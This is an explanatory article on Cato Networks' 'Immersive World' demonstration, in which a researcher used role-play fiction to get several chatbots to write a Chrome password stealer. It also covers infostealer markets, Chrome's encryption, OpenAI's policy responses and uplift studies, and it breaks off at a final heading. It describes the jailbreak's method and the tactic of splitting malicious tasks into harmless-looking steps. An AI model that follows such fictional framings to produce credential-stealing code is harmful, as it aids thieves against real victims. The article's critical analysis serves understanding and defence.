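# Cato Networks' 2025 "Immersive World" demonstration: chatbots, a Chrome password stealer and the "zero-knowledge threat actor"

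## Password-stealing malware and chatbot safeguards before the demonstration

In March 2025 Cato Networks, a network security company, reported that one of its researchers, who had no experience writing malware, had used the chatbots ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek to produce a working password stealer for the Google Chrome browser. The researcher set the requests inside a detailed fictional world where writing malware is legitimate, a method Cato named Immersive World. Forbes' *New AI Attack Compromises Google Chrome’s Password Manager* (2025) reported the news and included a reply from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which said that the code did not appear inherently malicious and that the result did not come from circumventing any safeguard.

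After the test, Cato warned of the "zero-knowledge threat actor", its term for an attacker who has a malicious aim but no technical skill and relies on AI for the rest. The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. Whether such a person is a new danger depends partly on what criminals could already get without AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools and information already available. For password stealers, a good deal of both had been available for years.

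### Infostealers and the trade in stolen logins

An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and other private data from an infected computer and sends them to an attacker. Infostealers often target browsers because people save their logins there. Browsers also store session cookies, small pieces of data that a website leaves after a login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. A stolen cookie can be more useful to an attacker than a stolen password because the user has already completed the login, often including entering a code sent to their phone. Google's *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) explains that the malware can copy existing cookies or wait for the user to log in somewhere new, and that many cookies stay valid for a long time.

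In July 2026 Microsoft described two campaigns that used ACR Stealer, an infostealer that its makers reportedly rent out, against business customers between late April and mid-June. Both used a fake prompt on a web page to trick victims into running a command. The malware then tried to steal saved passwords, cookies and login tokens from the browser, and looked for PDFs and other documents. In one campaign it also searched the folders that employees' computers share with the company's cloud storage.

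An employee's browser usually stores the logins for the company's email, its file storage and perhaps its administrative systems. An outsider who has those logins can sign in as the employee without attacking the company's network. Microsoft lists account compromise, unauthorised access to cloud services and further intrusion as possible results. Microsoft's account suggests that the attackers put far more effort into getting the program onto the machine and hiding it from security software than into the theft itself.

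Google notes that people who steal logins bundle, trade and sell the access they obtain. They usually sell it as "logs", each containing the data collected from an infected machine. A buyer who wants to get into a particular company can look for logs that contain a login to it, and doesn't need to use malware.

People can also take part in the infostealer trade without writing malware. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) ranks infostealers by the number of command-and-control servers, the machines through which attackers run the malware and receive the stolen data. Eight of the top ten in 2025 were available as a service, meaning that customers pay to use a program the developer maintains. Logs stolen by seven of the ten were on sale in underground forums. LummaC2, a rented product, accounted for more than 35% of all the infostealer servers the company detected, and Rhadamanthys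 for around 30%. Because these figures are based on servers, they show which products dominate the trade but not how much data is stolen in total.

Customers who rent LummaC2, known as affiliates, don't have to do the programming, but they still have to find victims. The developers supply the core servers, while affiliates find separate hosting for the fake pages and downloads that infect victims. Recorded Future found hosting firms that seemed to cater to affiliates, including one that advertised resistance to takedowns and accepted cryptocurrency without asking for identification. LummaC2 also came to offer affiliates a way to route their traffic through victims' computers, which helps them get past checks for logins from unfamiliar places.

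Police action has disrupted this market but not closed it. In May 2025 Microsoft, the US Department of Justice, Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre acted against LummaC2, but it was still the most prevalent infostealer of the year. Part of its total for the year dates from before the operation, but the group also moved to new hosting and kept operating. Rhadamanthys lost most of its ground only after a separate operation in November. New infostealers also appear quickly. SalatStealer, a rented program, first came to light in August 2025, and Recorded Future had already identified a substantial number of its users.

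LummaC2 had been around since 2022 and was the most prevalent infostealer in 2024, so in March 2025 a would-be thief with no programming skill could already rent a maintained product with servers included. The advantages a chatbot could add were therefore narrower than the ability to steal passwords. A homemade program would save the fee and avoid dealings with a criminal supplier, and antivirus products would not have seen that exact code before.

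### How Chrome protects saved passwords

Chrome encrypts the passwords it saves, so they cannot be read from the disk without a key. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, explains that Windows ties the passwords to the user's account through a built-in service called the Data Protection API. Only programs running under the same login can use the key.

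That keeps out other people who use the same computer and helps against some attacks by someone who gets hold of the machine. It does little against an infostealer, because when a user is tricked into starting a malicious program, Windows runs it under that user's login and treats its request for the key the same way as Chrome's.

According to the Chromium project, an attacker's code running under the user's account "can do anything you can do", which includes altering programs, changing settings and reading any file the user can read. The project therefore does not commit Chrome to resisting attacks from code already on the computer, and it does not count the exposure of saved passwords on an infected machine as a security bug. On some systems Chrome asks for a password before it displays a saved one, but the project says this is mainly to stop people from showing their passwords by accident,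 for instance while sharing a screen.

Google (2024) later tried to narrow this security gap in Chrome 127 for Windows with App-Bound Encryption, which ties decryption to the browser as well as to the user. When Chrome encrypts data, a separate service with higher privileges than ordinary programs writes Chrome's identity into the encrypted data. When a program later asks for decryption, the service compares that program's identity with the recorded one and refuses if they differ, even if the same user started both programs. Apple's Keychain, which Chrome uses for the same purpose on Macs, already worked in a similar way.

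Google did not promise that this would stop infostealers, but said that it "increases the cost of data theft". Malware now had to obtain higher privileges or tamper with Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to notice either step. Companies that do not let employees run downloaded files as administrators stood to gain most, because malware on their machines cannot get the privileges it needs simply by requesting them. The security journalist Cimpanu reported in *Stealer devs bypass Chrome's new cookie protection* that the developers of several leading infostealers had found ways round the new protection within months.

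App-Bound Encryption may not yet have protected passwords in Chrome 133, the early February 2025 version that Cato used in its test. In July 2024, Google said it would extend the protection to one kind of data at a time, starting with cookies, and intended to cover passwords, payment data and other login tokens in future releases. Chromium's *Chrome Security 2024 Q3 update* confirmed the launch for cookies. At the end of February 2025, *Q4 2024 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) reported that the team had finished building the protection for tokens that keep a user logged in and had begun experimenting with it, but did not mention passwords. Bawa's *Q1 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (2025), published in April, covers several ways of hardening App-Bound Encryption against attack and does not mention passwords either.

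According to Google's own record for early 2025, the new protection covered cookies, was experimental for login tokens and was planned for passwords. That record contains no announcement that the protection had been extended to passwords, but the team may have made the change without mentioning it in a quarterly summary. As late as October 2025, Bawa wrote in *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was consulting others at Google about extending the protection to unspecified "other classes of data". An undated Android Enterprise post, *5 ways our enterprise browser keeps reinforcing security*, lists saved passwords among the things that App-Bound Encryption protects, so Google did extend it to passwords at some point.

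If passwords were still under the older arrangement in February 2025, a program could steal them from Chrome 133 without defeating Chrome's newest defence. It only had to run under the victim's login, a situation Chromium had long said it could not protect against. Such a program would do real harm on a victim's computer, but writing it would take less programming skill, from a person or a chatbot, than the phrase "compromises Chrome's password manager" suggests.

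Google has since put more weight on making stolen data useless. In its 2026 post on cookies, it concedes that no software-only defence can reliably stop cookie theft once sophisticated malware is on a machine, on any operating system. It proposes cryptographically binding each login session to a particular device, so that a cookie copied to another computer does not work. This does not protect against the use of a stolen password, which a thief can type in anywhere. The defence against that is a second login step or a quick change of password.

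### How chatbots come to refuse requests for malware

The other barrier in Cato's test was the chatbots' safeguards, the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. A language model starts out without safeguards. In the first and longest stage, it learns to predict text by training on a vast collection that includes software, programming manuals and much writing about computer security. A model that has learned to program well from this material has also learned much of what it needs to write malware, because both draw on the same knowledge.

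Chatbots learn to refuse requests in a later stage of training. The developer collects example requests with good and bad answers, rated by people or other AI models, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The preferred answer to an ordinary programming question is working code, while an open request to write a virus should get a refusal, perhaps with an offer to explain how to defend against one. The model acquires a tendency to respond this way, spread across its many numerical settings. It contains no list of banned programs, so the developer cannot look up how it will respond to a request that nobody has tried. Many companies also add separate filters, which scan the user's messages or the model's answers and can block either, and they may suspend accounts that break their rules.

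The model and the filters have only the text of the conversation, and for much security work the text does not show whether a request is legitimate. A program that recovers saved passwords from a browser is as useful to a thief as it is to someone who has forgotten a login, an investigator examining a seized laptop, or a tester hired to attack a company's systems. Such code is dual-use, meaning that it can serve lawful or criminal purposes depending on who runs it and where. Much of an infostealer is more ordinary still, since many legitimate programs also read files and send data over a network.

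A developer could have its model refuse every request in this area, but that would fail many honest programmers and security staff. Companies also train against refusing reasonable requests, because doing so makes a chatbot a bad product. When preventing misuse conflicts with being helpful, the model has to rely on cues in the conversation, such as the user's stated purpose, the vocabulary, and everything written so far. It will usually refuse someone who announces a plan to rob strangers. If the user describes the task as an exercise for a security course, the model may provide the same code without comment, and often that is the right result.

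A jailbreak exploits this dependence on context by wording a request so that a model does what its safeguards should make it refuse. Safety training can cover only a small part of the ways to ask for something, and models refuse less reliably as requests move away from the training examples. Fiction moves requests a long way from those examples. Models also learn to help with stories, stay in character and accept the premises of an invented world, which are useful habits in a writing assistant. Role-play was therefore a well-known weakness long before 2025. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing prompts that cast it as a character exempt from its own rules. Developers trained their models against the prompts they came across, but users kept finding new ones.

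## What Cato's researcher did and what the demonstration can show

By March 2025, using role-play to get round a chatbot's safeguards was nothing new. Cato reported that a man who had never written malware had now used it to produce a working infostealer. The company announced this on 18 March in a press release, Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025), alongside the first annual report from its threat research team, Cato CTRL. That report draws on 1.46 trillion network flows from more than 3,000 customers, but the evidence for the jailbreak comes only from the work of one team member, Vitaly Simonovich, in a test environment.

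### The test and its results

Simonovich got results from four models: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Microsoft Copilot, and GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*, he set up Chrome 133 and filled its password manager with fake logins, so that no real person's data was at risk and he could recognise the correct output. He then drew each model into a long story set in a world where writing malware is a legitimate craft, gave it a role, and steered the story towards the program he wanted.

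According to Burt's *Cato Uses LLM-Developed Fictional World to Create Jailbreak Technique*, the program had to reach the passwords saved in Chrome, decrypt them, and find the one that belonged to a particular character. All four models eventually wrote working code. In a passage that Forbes quotes, Cato's researchers took the recovered logins as proof that both the method and the program worked.

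Simonovich told IT Brew, in an interview for *Want to hack an LLM?*, that the GPT-4o run took five to six hours. He had another OpenAI model, o1-mini, write the fictional setting, which he then gave to GPT-4o. His early requests to GPT-4o were vague, and when the code failed he sent back the error details and asked again. It is less clear how long Copilot and the two DeepSeek models took. In August, after another interview with Simonovich, VentureBeat (2025) wrote that he had shown how to turn any enterprise AI tool into a malware development platform in under six hours, but the only run the article describes also used ChatGPT.

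Simonovich told IT Brew that the method did not work on Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Cato left this out of its press release, and its download page for the *2025 Cato CTRL Threat Report* credits him with a narrative that "fooled every security guardrail". Infosecurity Magazine wrote that he had succeeded with "all four GenAI tools tested", which implies that there were no failures.

Simonovich's story worked on four of the six chatbots he tried, which suggests that some companies' safeguards resisted it better than others, rather than that safeguards in general cannot resist this kind of story. His failure with Gemini and Claude is not strong evidence that their safeguards are better, because the interview doesn't record which versions he tried or how long he kept trying, and he needed most of a working day to get what he wanted from GPT-4o.

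The four models that produced the code also come from only two families. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, though it adds safeguards of its own, and DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3.

### One tester and no comparison

One tester is enough to establish the narrowest claim, which is that a model can, in the middle of a story about malware, write a program that recovers Chrome passwords.

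It is harder to tell whether the story made the difference. To find out, Simonovich would have had to ask the same models for the same program without the fiction, once as an open request for a password stealer and once as an ordinary programming job, such as recovering his own saved logins. Neither Cato's announcement nor the press coverage mentions such a test. If a model would have written the code anyway, Immersive World was unnecessary and did not jailbreak it, which is roughly what OpenAI's denial amounts to.

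There was some reason to suspect this of DeepSeek. Kevin Gosschalk, who runs the security company Arkose Labs, had recently shown IT Brew that DeepSeek could write a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving up a login or other information, from a simple prompt with no fantasy in it. This is only a hint, because asking for a deceptive email is different from asking for a password stealer.

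The accounts also don't include the number of attempts. Chatbots' answers vary between conversations, and a method that works on every second try is a bigger problem than one that works on every fiftieth. But Simonovich said on the day of publication that the attack "still works", so he had presumably repeated at least part of it.

The test provides the least evidence about uplift, which the warning about zero-knowledge threat actors depends on. When IT Brew asked whether an unskilled criminal would want to spend hours writing prompts, Simonovich said yes, because previously "they needed maybe weeks or months". The test did not check his estimate. That would require a second group of people with the same task, a search engine and whatever code they could find, but no chatbot. Programs that recover saved Chrome passwords have been free to download for years. Someone who found one and got it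 running in an afternoon would match Simonovich's time, and someone who rented an infostealer would probably beat it.

Outsiders can check little of this. Cato showed snippets of the prompts and a picture of the output from the program that GPT-4o wrote, but said it would not disclose the complete code. Withholding a working password stealer is the responsible choice, but it means readers have to rely on a company that invented the method, ran the test, judged the result and sells security products to the businesses it was warning. The closest thing to an outside check came from two of the companies whose models Simonovich used. OpenAI reviewed the report and the code shown in it, and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat, acknowledged the issue and made fixes to Copilot. Google declined Cato's offer to review the infostealer's code.

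### What the program did not have to do

None of the three objectives Burt lists involves sending the passwords to an attacker. Simonovich also ran the program in an environment he controlled, so he did not have to trick a victim into starting it.

That is a large part of the work in real attacks, such as the ACR Stealer campaigns. A chatbot might help with it too, but Cato did not test this.

The published accounts don't describe any test of the password stealer against antivirus software. New code may get past scanners that check for known malware, but many security products also monitor how programs behave, and an unfamiliar program opening the browser's password store is the sort of behavior they are designed to detect.

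Simonovich's final program was closer to a password recovery tool than a complete infostealer, though it could serve as one component of an infostealer. It also did not break into Chrome in the usual sense. HotHardware's *Researcher Alarmingly Tricks DeepSeek And Other AIs Into Building Malware* refers to a vulnerability found in Chrome 133, but Cato did not announce one, and a program running under the user's own login may not have needed one.

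### How inexperienced the researcher was

Cato describes Simonovich as a researcher "with no prior malware coding experience". According to his staff biography, Cato Networks' *Vitaly Simonovich*, he has more than eight years of experience in cybersecurity, mainly in application and data security. He led teams of security analysts and researchers at Incapsula and Imperva, teaches cybersecurity at local colleges, and solves capture-the-flag challenges in his free time. In these hacking puzzles, players typically break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

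Simonovich had also helped to run a capture-the-flag event on a subject very close to that of the test. In April 2024, almost a year before Cato published the test, Cato Networks (2024) announced that he and a colleague would host the event at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering. Visitors were to hack a language model at increasing levels of difficulty through prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a model depart from its instructions. So he was not a beginner at getting round safeguards, even if he lacked experience writing malware.

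None of this contradicts Cato's sentence. Many people spend years defending applications without ever writing malware, and IT Brew calls Simonovich "not a natural coder". VentureBeat adds that he began as an electrical technician in the Israeli Air Force and taught himself security, and argues that this lends more weight to his findings, but he was still a professional. In July 2025, four months after Cato published the test, Simonovich (2025) published an analysis in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* of LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model as part of its attack. This doesn't prove what he knew when he ran the test, but it suggests he was comfortable reading malware, if not writing it.

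His background could have helped at several points. He knew that infostealers target the browser's password manager and how to set up a safe place to test such malware. He asked GPT-4o to work in C++, and somebody has to run C++ code through a separate tool, a compiler, to turn it into a program. In a passage of its report that appears in SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI*, Cato calls the work a collaboration between humans and machines and writes, "We offered suggestions, feedback, and guidance." The "we" leaves open whether colleagues helped him.

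Cato has a reasonable answer to this. SecurityWeek and IT Brew both report that nobody told the models how to extract or decrypt Chrome's passwords. Simonovich gave them simple instructions and passed back the code's output, so the specialist knowledge came from the models. A beginner may have been able to do much of the rest. Beginners can paste an error message into a chatbot without understanding it, and they can ask a chatbot how to install a compiler. The result is also easy to check, because the program either displays the saved passwords or it doesn't.

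How well the test supports Cato's warning therefore depends on what the "guidance" was. If Simonovich mostly reported errors and kept the story going, a patient amateur might have done as well, and the test would be evidence for the warning. If he noticed when a model's approach was going to fail and suggested a better one, he was supplying the skill that the zero-knowledge threat actor is supposed to lack. The full conversations would show which he did, but the snippets Cato released are too short. On the available evidence, a security professional got these models to fill a gap in his own knowledge. That is a narrower result than Cato's headline, but still an uncomfortable one for companies that train their models to refuse such requests.

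### How "malware coding" became "coding"

Cato described Simonovich carefully but drew much less careful conclusions from his test. In the same press release, it stated that "any individual, anywhere, with off-the-shelf tools, can launch attacks on enterprises", and on its download page it shortened this to "anyone can launch an attack". Cato had therefore generalized from one security researcher to everyone before any journalist covered the story.

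Some outlets also changed the description of the researcher. Forbes and SC Media's *Popular AI tools tricked to create malware for Chrome browser* both specified that his inexperience was in malware. But HEAL Security's summary of the SC Media story, under the same headline, says that even people "with no prior coding experience" can manipulate a model into creating malware. HotHardware also dropped the malware qualification when describing Simonovich himself, and called him a user with no particular knowledge.

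Leaving out the word "malware" makes a large difference, because most professional programmers have no experience of writing malware. It would not be surprising if one of them managed it in six hours with a chatbot's help. A person who has never programmed would be much closer to the attacker Cato was warning about, but Cato did not test such a person.

Other writers described the test accurately but broadened its conclusion. Anvilogic's *New LLM Jailbreak "Immersive World" Proves AI Can Be Manipulated* (2025) quotes the key sentence of Cato's report in full, including the word "malware", and then concludes that AI enables "non-technical users" to generate sophisticated malware. TechRadar's *Not even fairy tales are safe* extends the researcher's inexperience to criminals in general, who "now need no prior experience in creating malicious code". By August, VentureBeat was writing "no coding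 required".

Burt more cautiously described an attacker with "relatively rudimentary coding skills". This is probably closer to the truth than most versions, but it is still a guess, because neither Cato nor the reporters who covered the demonstration said how well Simonovich could program beforehand.

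## How OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google responded

Cato contacted the companies before it published its report. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged the disclosure but gave Cato no further response, and DeepSeek never replied. Google, whose browser was the target, also acknowledged the message but declined to look at the code. The press accounts don't date these exchanges, so it is unclear how long the companies had to act before Cato went public on 18 March 2025.

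OpenAI disputed the finding the next day, 19 March, in a statement that its spokesperson Niko Felix sent to IT Brew. Forbes had added the same text to its story by 21 March. Felix wrote that OpenAI had carefully reviewed the report and that the code in it did not appear "inherently malicious". The scenario, Felix wrote, was "consistent with normal model behavior" and did not result from circumventing any safeguard. Felix added that ChatGPT writes code but does not execute it, and invited researchers to report concerns through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, or through a feedback form on model behavior.

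Google pointed the press to Safe Browsing, its service that warns people about dangerous sites and downloads. Safe Browsing is meant to stop an infostealer before it runs, which fits Google's position on malware already running on a computer. Microsoft and DeepSeek did not answer IT Brew's request for comment.

Little is publicly known about what the companies changed afterwards. Simonovich said on 18 March that the technique still worked, and Tech Monitor noted that Cato's report does not indicate whether any company had patched or updated its models. The only reported fixes appear to be those to Copilot, which VentureBeat mentioned in August, and no retest seems to have been published. Ordinary ChatGPT users can no longer repeat the original run because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Developers' access was unchanged at that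 point. Testing a newer model would not show whether OpenAI ever fixed GPT-4o.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

Etay Maor, Cato's chief security strategist, said in the company's announcement that the technique "should have been blocked by GenAI guardrails. It wasn't." His statement and OpenAI's reply could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If ChatGPT had no safeguard against writing this kind of program, Simonovich had nothing to circumvent, but Maor could still argue that ChatGPT should have had one. The dispute is therefore about whether ChatGPT should have refused.

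Some of the better evidence for Cato came from Business Insider, which found that ChatGPT usually refused direct requests for malware, so the fictional setting seems to have changed the outcome. But asking directly for malware makes a harmful purpose clear, and ChatGPT may have refused because of that purpose rather than the program itself.

OpenAI's case rests on the fact that the program shows saved passwords to the person running it, as a lawful recovery tool would. Felix assessed only the code that Cato had chosen to show, but Cato's description of the complete program gives little reason to think the rest was worse. The claim about safeguards has weaker support because Felix, like Cato, did not mention any attempt to make the same request without the fiction. "Normal model behavior" is also ambiguous. It could mean that ChatGPT often writes such code or that OpenAI is content for it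 to do so, and only the second would answer Maor.

OpenAI is right if we judge only the code, because a program with ordinary lawful uses does not become malware when a fictional character wants it. A model can apply this standard easily because it can inspect the code it is writing. But a model that judged only the code would have no reason to refuse someone who asked for the same program to rob a flatmate, and a thief could request harmless-looking parts one at a time and assemble them into a complete infostealer.

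Cato has a stronger case if the program's stated purpose decides the matter. The conversation treated the program as malware for use against an adversary. But the malicious purpose belonged to a character, and crime writers often give their characters such purposes. A novel doesn't need a working program, however, which weakens this excuse. Once Simonovich was reporting errors from real runs, the conversation contained evidence that someone was using the code outside the story, though not that he was using it on anyone else's computer.

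If only the user's conduct counts, nothing harmful happened, because Simonovich ran the program in a test environment with fake logins. Felix's remark that ChatGPT does not execute code makes most sense on this view, which treats whoever runs the program on a victim's machine as the thief. However, OpenAI can see the conversation but usually not what the user does with the code afterwards. It can close the accounts of criminals it identifies, as it did in 2025, but by then they may already have the program.

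### OpenAI's rules on fiction and dual-use code

Five weeks before Cato announced its result, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented it as a full account of the reasons its models should refuse requests, so it is the natural place to check Felix's claim.

The 12 February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models not to provide "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit activities. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, they should give a factual answer without step-by-step instructions that could increase the risk. Read strictly, this counts against ChatGPT, because working code is highly actionable. But OpenAI's examples for the rule concern pathogens, bombs and drugs, and a model that applied it to all dual-use code could hardly help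 with security work.

OpenAI also gives a lot of weight to what users reveal about their intentions. A model should refuse someone who indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give another person the same information, because helping would implicitly endorse the purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for one user but refuses another who wants the figure in order to buy explosives. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should assume good intentions and comply without asking about the user's purpose.

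OpenAI acknowledges that users can exploit this by lying. It says its models should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could misuse the answer. The company calls this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and handles it through its usage policies, under which it may act against the user's account. Felix's statement is consistent with that reasoning.

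Fiction is harder to classify under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI treats disguised content, such as text in a cipher or another language, as equivalent to the plain version, and a program stays the same when a story surrounds it. The ban on sexual content involving minors expressly covers fiction, but the rules on illicit behavior do not settle whether a character's criminal intent counts as the user's. Cato's reading seems slightly stronger for a conversation that openly treated the program as malware and continued until the code worked, but OpenAI's is plausible.

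OpenAI has barely changed these passages since. The *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October keeps the shoplifting example, the rule on stated intent and the instruction to assume good intentions. It also lists severe harms that the models must never facilitate, including the creation of cyber weapons, but the list is about harms on the scale of terrorism and war crimes. A program that reads one browser's passwords would fit poorly there. OpenAI's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change on malware or dual-use code, though both updates included unspecified minor edits.

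### Why the finding fits poorly into vulnerability disclosure

Software companies have an established routine for handling security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company reproduces it, and the researcher usually withholds the details while the company writes a patch. Many flaws also get a public identifier, called a CVE number, that customers can use to check whether they are running a vulnerable version. This routine requires a defined flaw, something a particular piece of software does that its makers did not intend and that it stops doing after the patch.

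Cato began the same way, but OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct. It could train a model to resist Simonovich's story and still leave the model open to many others. A fix is also hard to confirm, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester gave up too early. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases.

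The routine also depends on the researcher and the company agreeing that something is wrong. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature", which is true only when the target is clear. It was unclear for Immersive World, and OpenAI gives part of the reason in the same post, which says that a model rarely has information about the user's intent or how its output will be used.

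Responsibility was also divided, because Cato's technique involved models from three companies and a browser from a fourth. Google had some reason to decline the code, given what it had already said about Chrome's limits, but reviewing it would have taken little effort and could have provided an outside check on whether the program worked.

Cato also published while the technique still worked, according to its researcher. With an ordinary software flaw, publishing before a patch existed would have exposed users. The decision is easier to defend here because a complete fix might never have come and role-play was already a familiar weakness.

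Customers got little information they could act on. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has a copy of the Forbes story, but businesses that use Copilot cannot learn from it which versions had the problem or whether Microsoft has fixed them. Researchers also face some uncertainty. An undated copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", which is hard to reconcile with Felix's invitation to report concerns. That wording may not have applied in March 2025.

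### Trusted Access for Cyber

In 2026 OpenAI began to rely more on identifying who was making a request. On 5 February it announced a pilot program in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside a new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them, and that its restrictions had hindered legitimate work.

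OpenAI trains the model to refuse "clearly malicious requests like stealing credentials" and uses automated classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. Users who do riskier security work can request trusted access by verifying their identity, and research teams that need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only program. Even trusted users may not create or deploy malware, extract data or test systems without permission.

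OpenAI expanded the program in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less often when vetted users ask for help with defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also added tiers so that members who provide further proof that they are legitimate defenders can request more access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

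TechRound quotes OpenAI as saying that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the trust signals around them and their level of access. OpenAI had defended ChatGPT in March 2025 largely by pointing to the code, but a year later it was basing its policy on the view that code and requests often reveal too little.

Cato is now among the verified users. On 1 May, its vice president of research, Menahem (2026), announced in *Cato Joins OpenAI’s Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) to Advance AI-Driven Defense* that its research and security teams had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and would use it to find and prioritise software vulnerabilities. He did not mention Immersive World. In June, Cato joined a second OpenAI scheme, which Cato Networks' *Cato Advances Enterprise Defense, Joining the OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* presents as a way to bring advanced AI into its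 own products. Neither announcement retracts Maor's criticism, but Cato now has a business interest in good relations with OpenAI, which is relevant when judging any future tests it runs on ChatGPT.

Trusted access should help security professionals like Simonovich, who can now identify themselves instead of inventing a fictional world. It does much less to stop the zero-knowledge threat actor. An unskilled criminal is unlikely to volunteer for an identity check and would use the ordinary model, where OpenAI still depends on refusals and classifiers. OpenAI trains that model to refuse clearly malicious requests, but a cover story is meant to hide the malice. Verified accounts may also become worth stealing, since an infostealer that copies a researcher's session cookie could give a thief access to the more permissive model.

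Identity checks also work only where the developer controls access. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 and V3, two of the four models that wrote Simonovich's program. People who run them on their own hardware have no account for DeepSeek to verify or close.

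## Can people without malware skills now make it? Other tests and criminal cases

How much these gaps matter depends on what an unskilled person can do with a model. In the March 2025 announcement, Simonovich said that zero-knowledge threat actors posed a high risk "because the barrier to creating malware is now substantially lowered". Cato Networks called their rise "a fundamental shift in the threat landscape" and said it showed the need for "proactive and comprehensive AI security strategies", which are close to what the company sells.

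The warning can mean three things. The first is that a beginner can get working malware out of a chatbot, and Simonovich's sentence covers only this. The second is that the beginner can also complete an attack by reaching a victim, getting past security software and using what the malware collects. This would have to be true for any individual to be able to launch attacks on enterprises, as Cato states. The third is that a chatbot helps a beginner more than free tools, a search engine or a rented infostealer would, which would have to be true for a "fundamental shift".

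### Tenable's test of DeepSeek R1

Another security company, Tenable, published a similar test, *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, on 13 March 2025, five days before Cato. Its researchers asked R1, one of the models Simonovich used, for a keylogger, which records what someone types, and simple ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. R1 refused an open request for a keylogger, but the researchers found its safeguards trivial to get round, even without a fictional world.

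They had more trouble with the code. The keylogger had four errors that each stopped it from working properly. R1 could not fix any of them when asked, so the researchers fixed them by hand. R1 also had difficulty hiding the keylogger from Windows' list of running programs. None of the ransomware samples would compile without manual editing, though the researchers eventually got a few to run.

Simonovich had relied on sending errors back until the code worked, at least with GPT-4o. The same approach failed in Tenable's test, where a beginner would probably have been stuck. The results are compatible, because a program that reads saved passwords may be easier to write than a keylogger. Tenable also thought R1 could help someone with no experience of malicious code learn the relevant concepts quickly. But people who worked in security ran both tests, so neither shows how far a beginner would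 get.

### Novices with and without AI

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a later study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, made the kind of comparison that Cato's test lacked. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a "script kiddie" might realistically try. The term is slang for a low-skill attacker who usually depends on other people's tools. Some attempts used code written by mid-2025 models, while the others relied only on the internet.

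Participants with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the true benefit could be very small or fairly large. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. In a separate task-by-task comparison, a random participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of beating one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. That result was not statistically significant, probably because there were only eight tasks.

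Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Che and colleagues also found that models rarely refused a harmful task when it was split into harmless-looking steps, even when the same models recognised the danger in a separate evaluation. This is some of the better evidence for uplift, but getting one step further is much less than completing an attack.

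The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger experiment from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attacks from start to finish on systems prepared for the study. The attacks required them to break into computers and find and exploit vulnerabilities, so the study did not test whether they could write an infostealer.

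Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI. The estimated effects of AI were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference.

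AI helped novices most at the beginning of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a different result from a three-day capture-the-flag competition run by Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

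### Why results from 2025 go out of date

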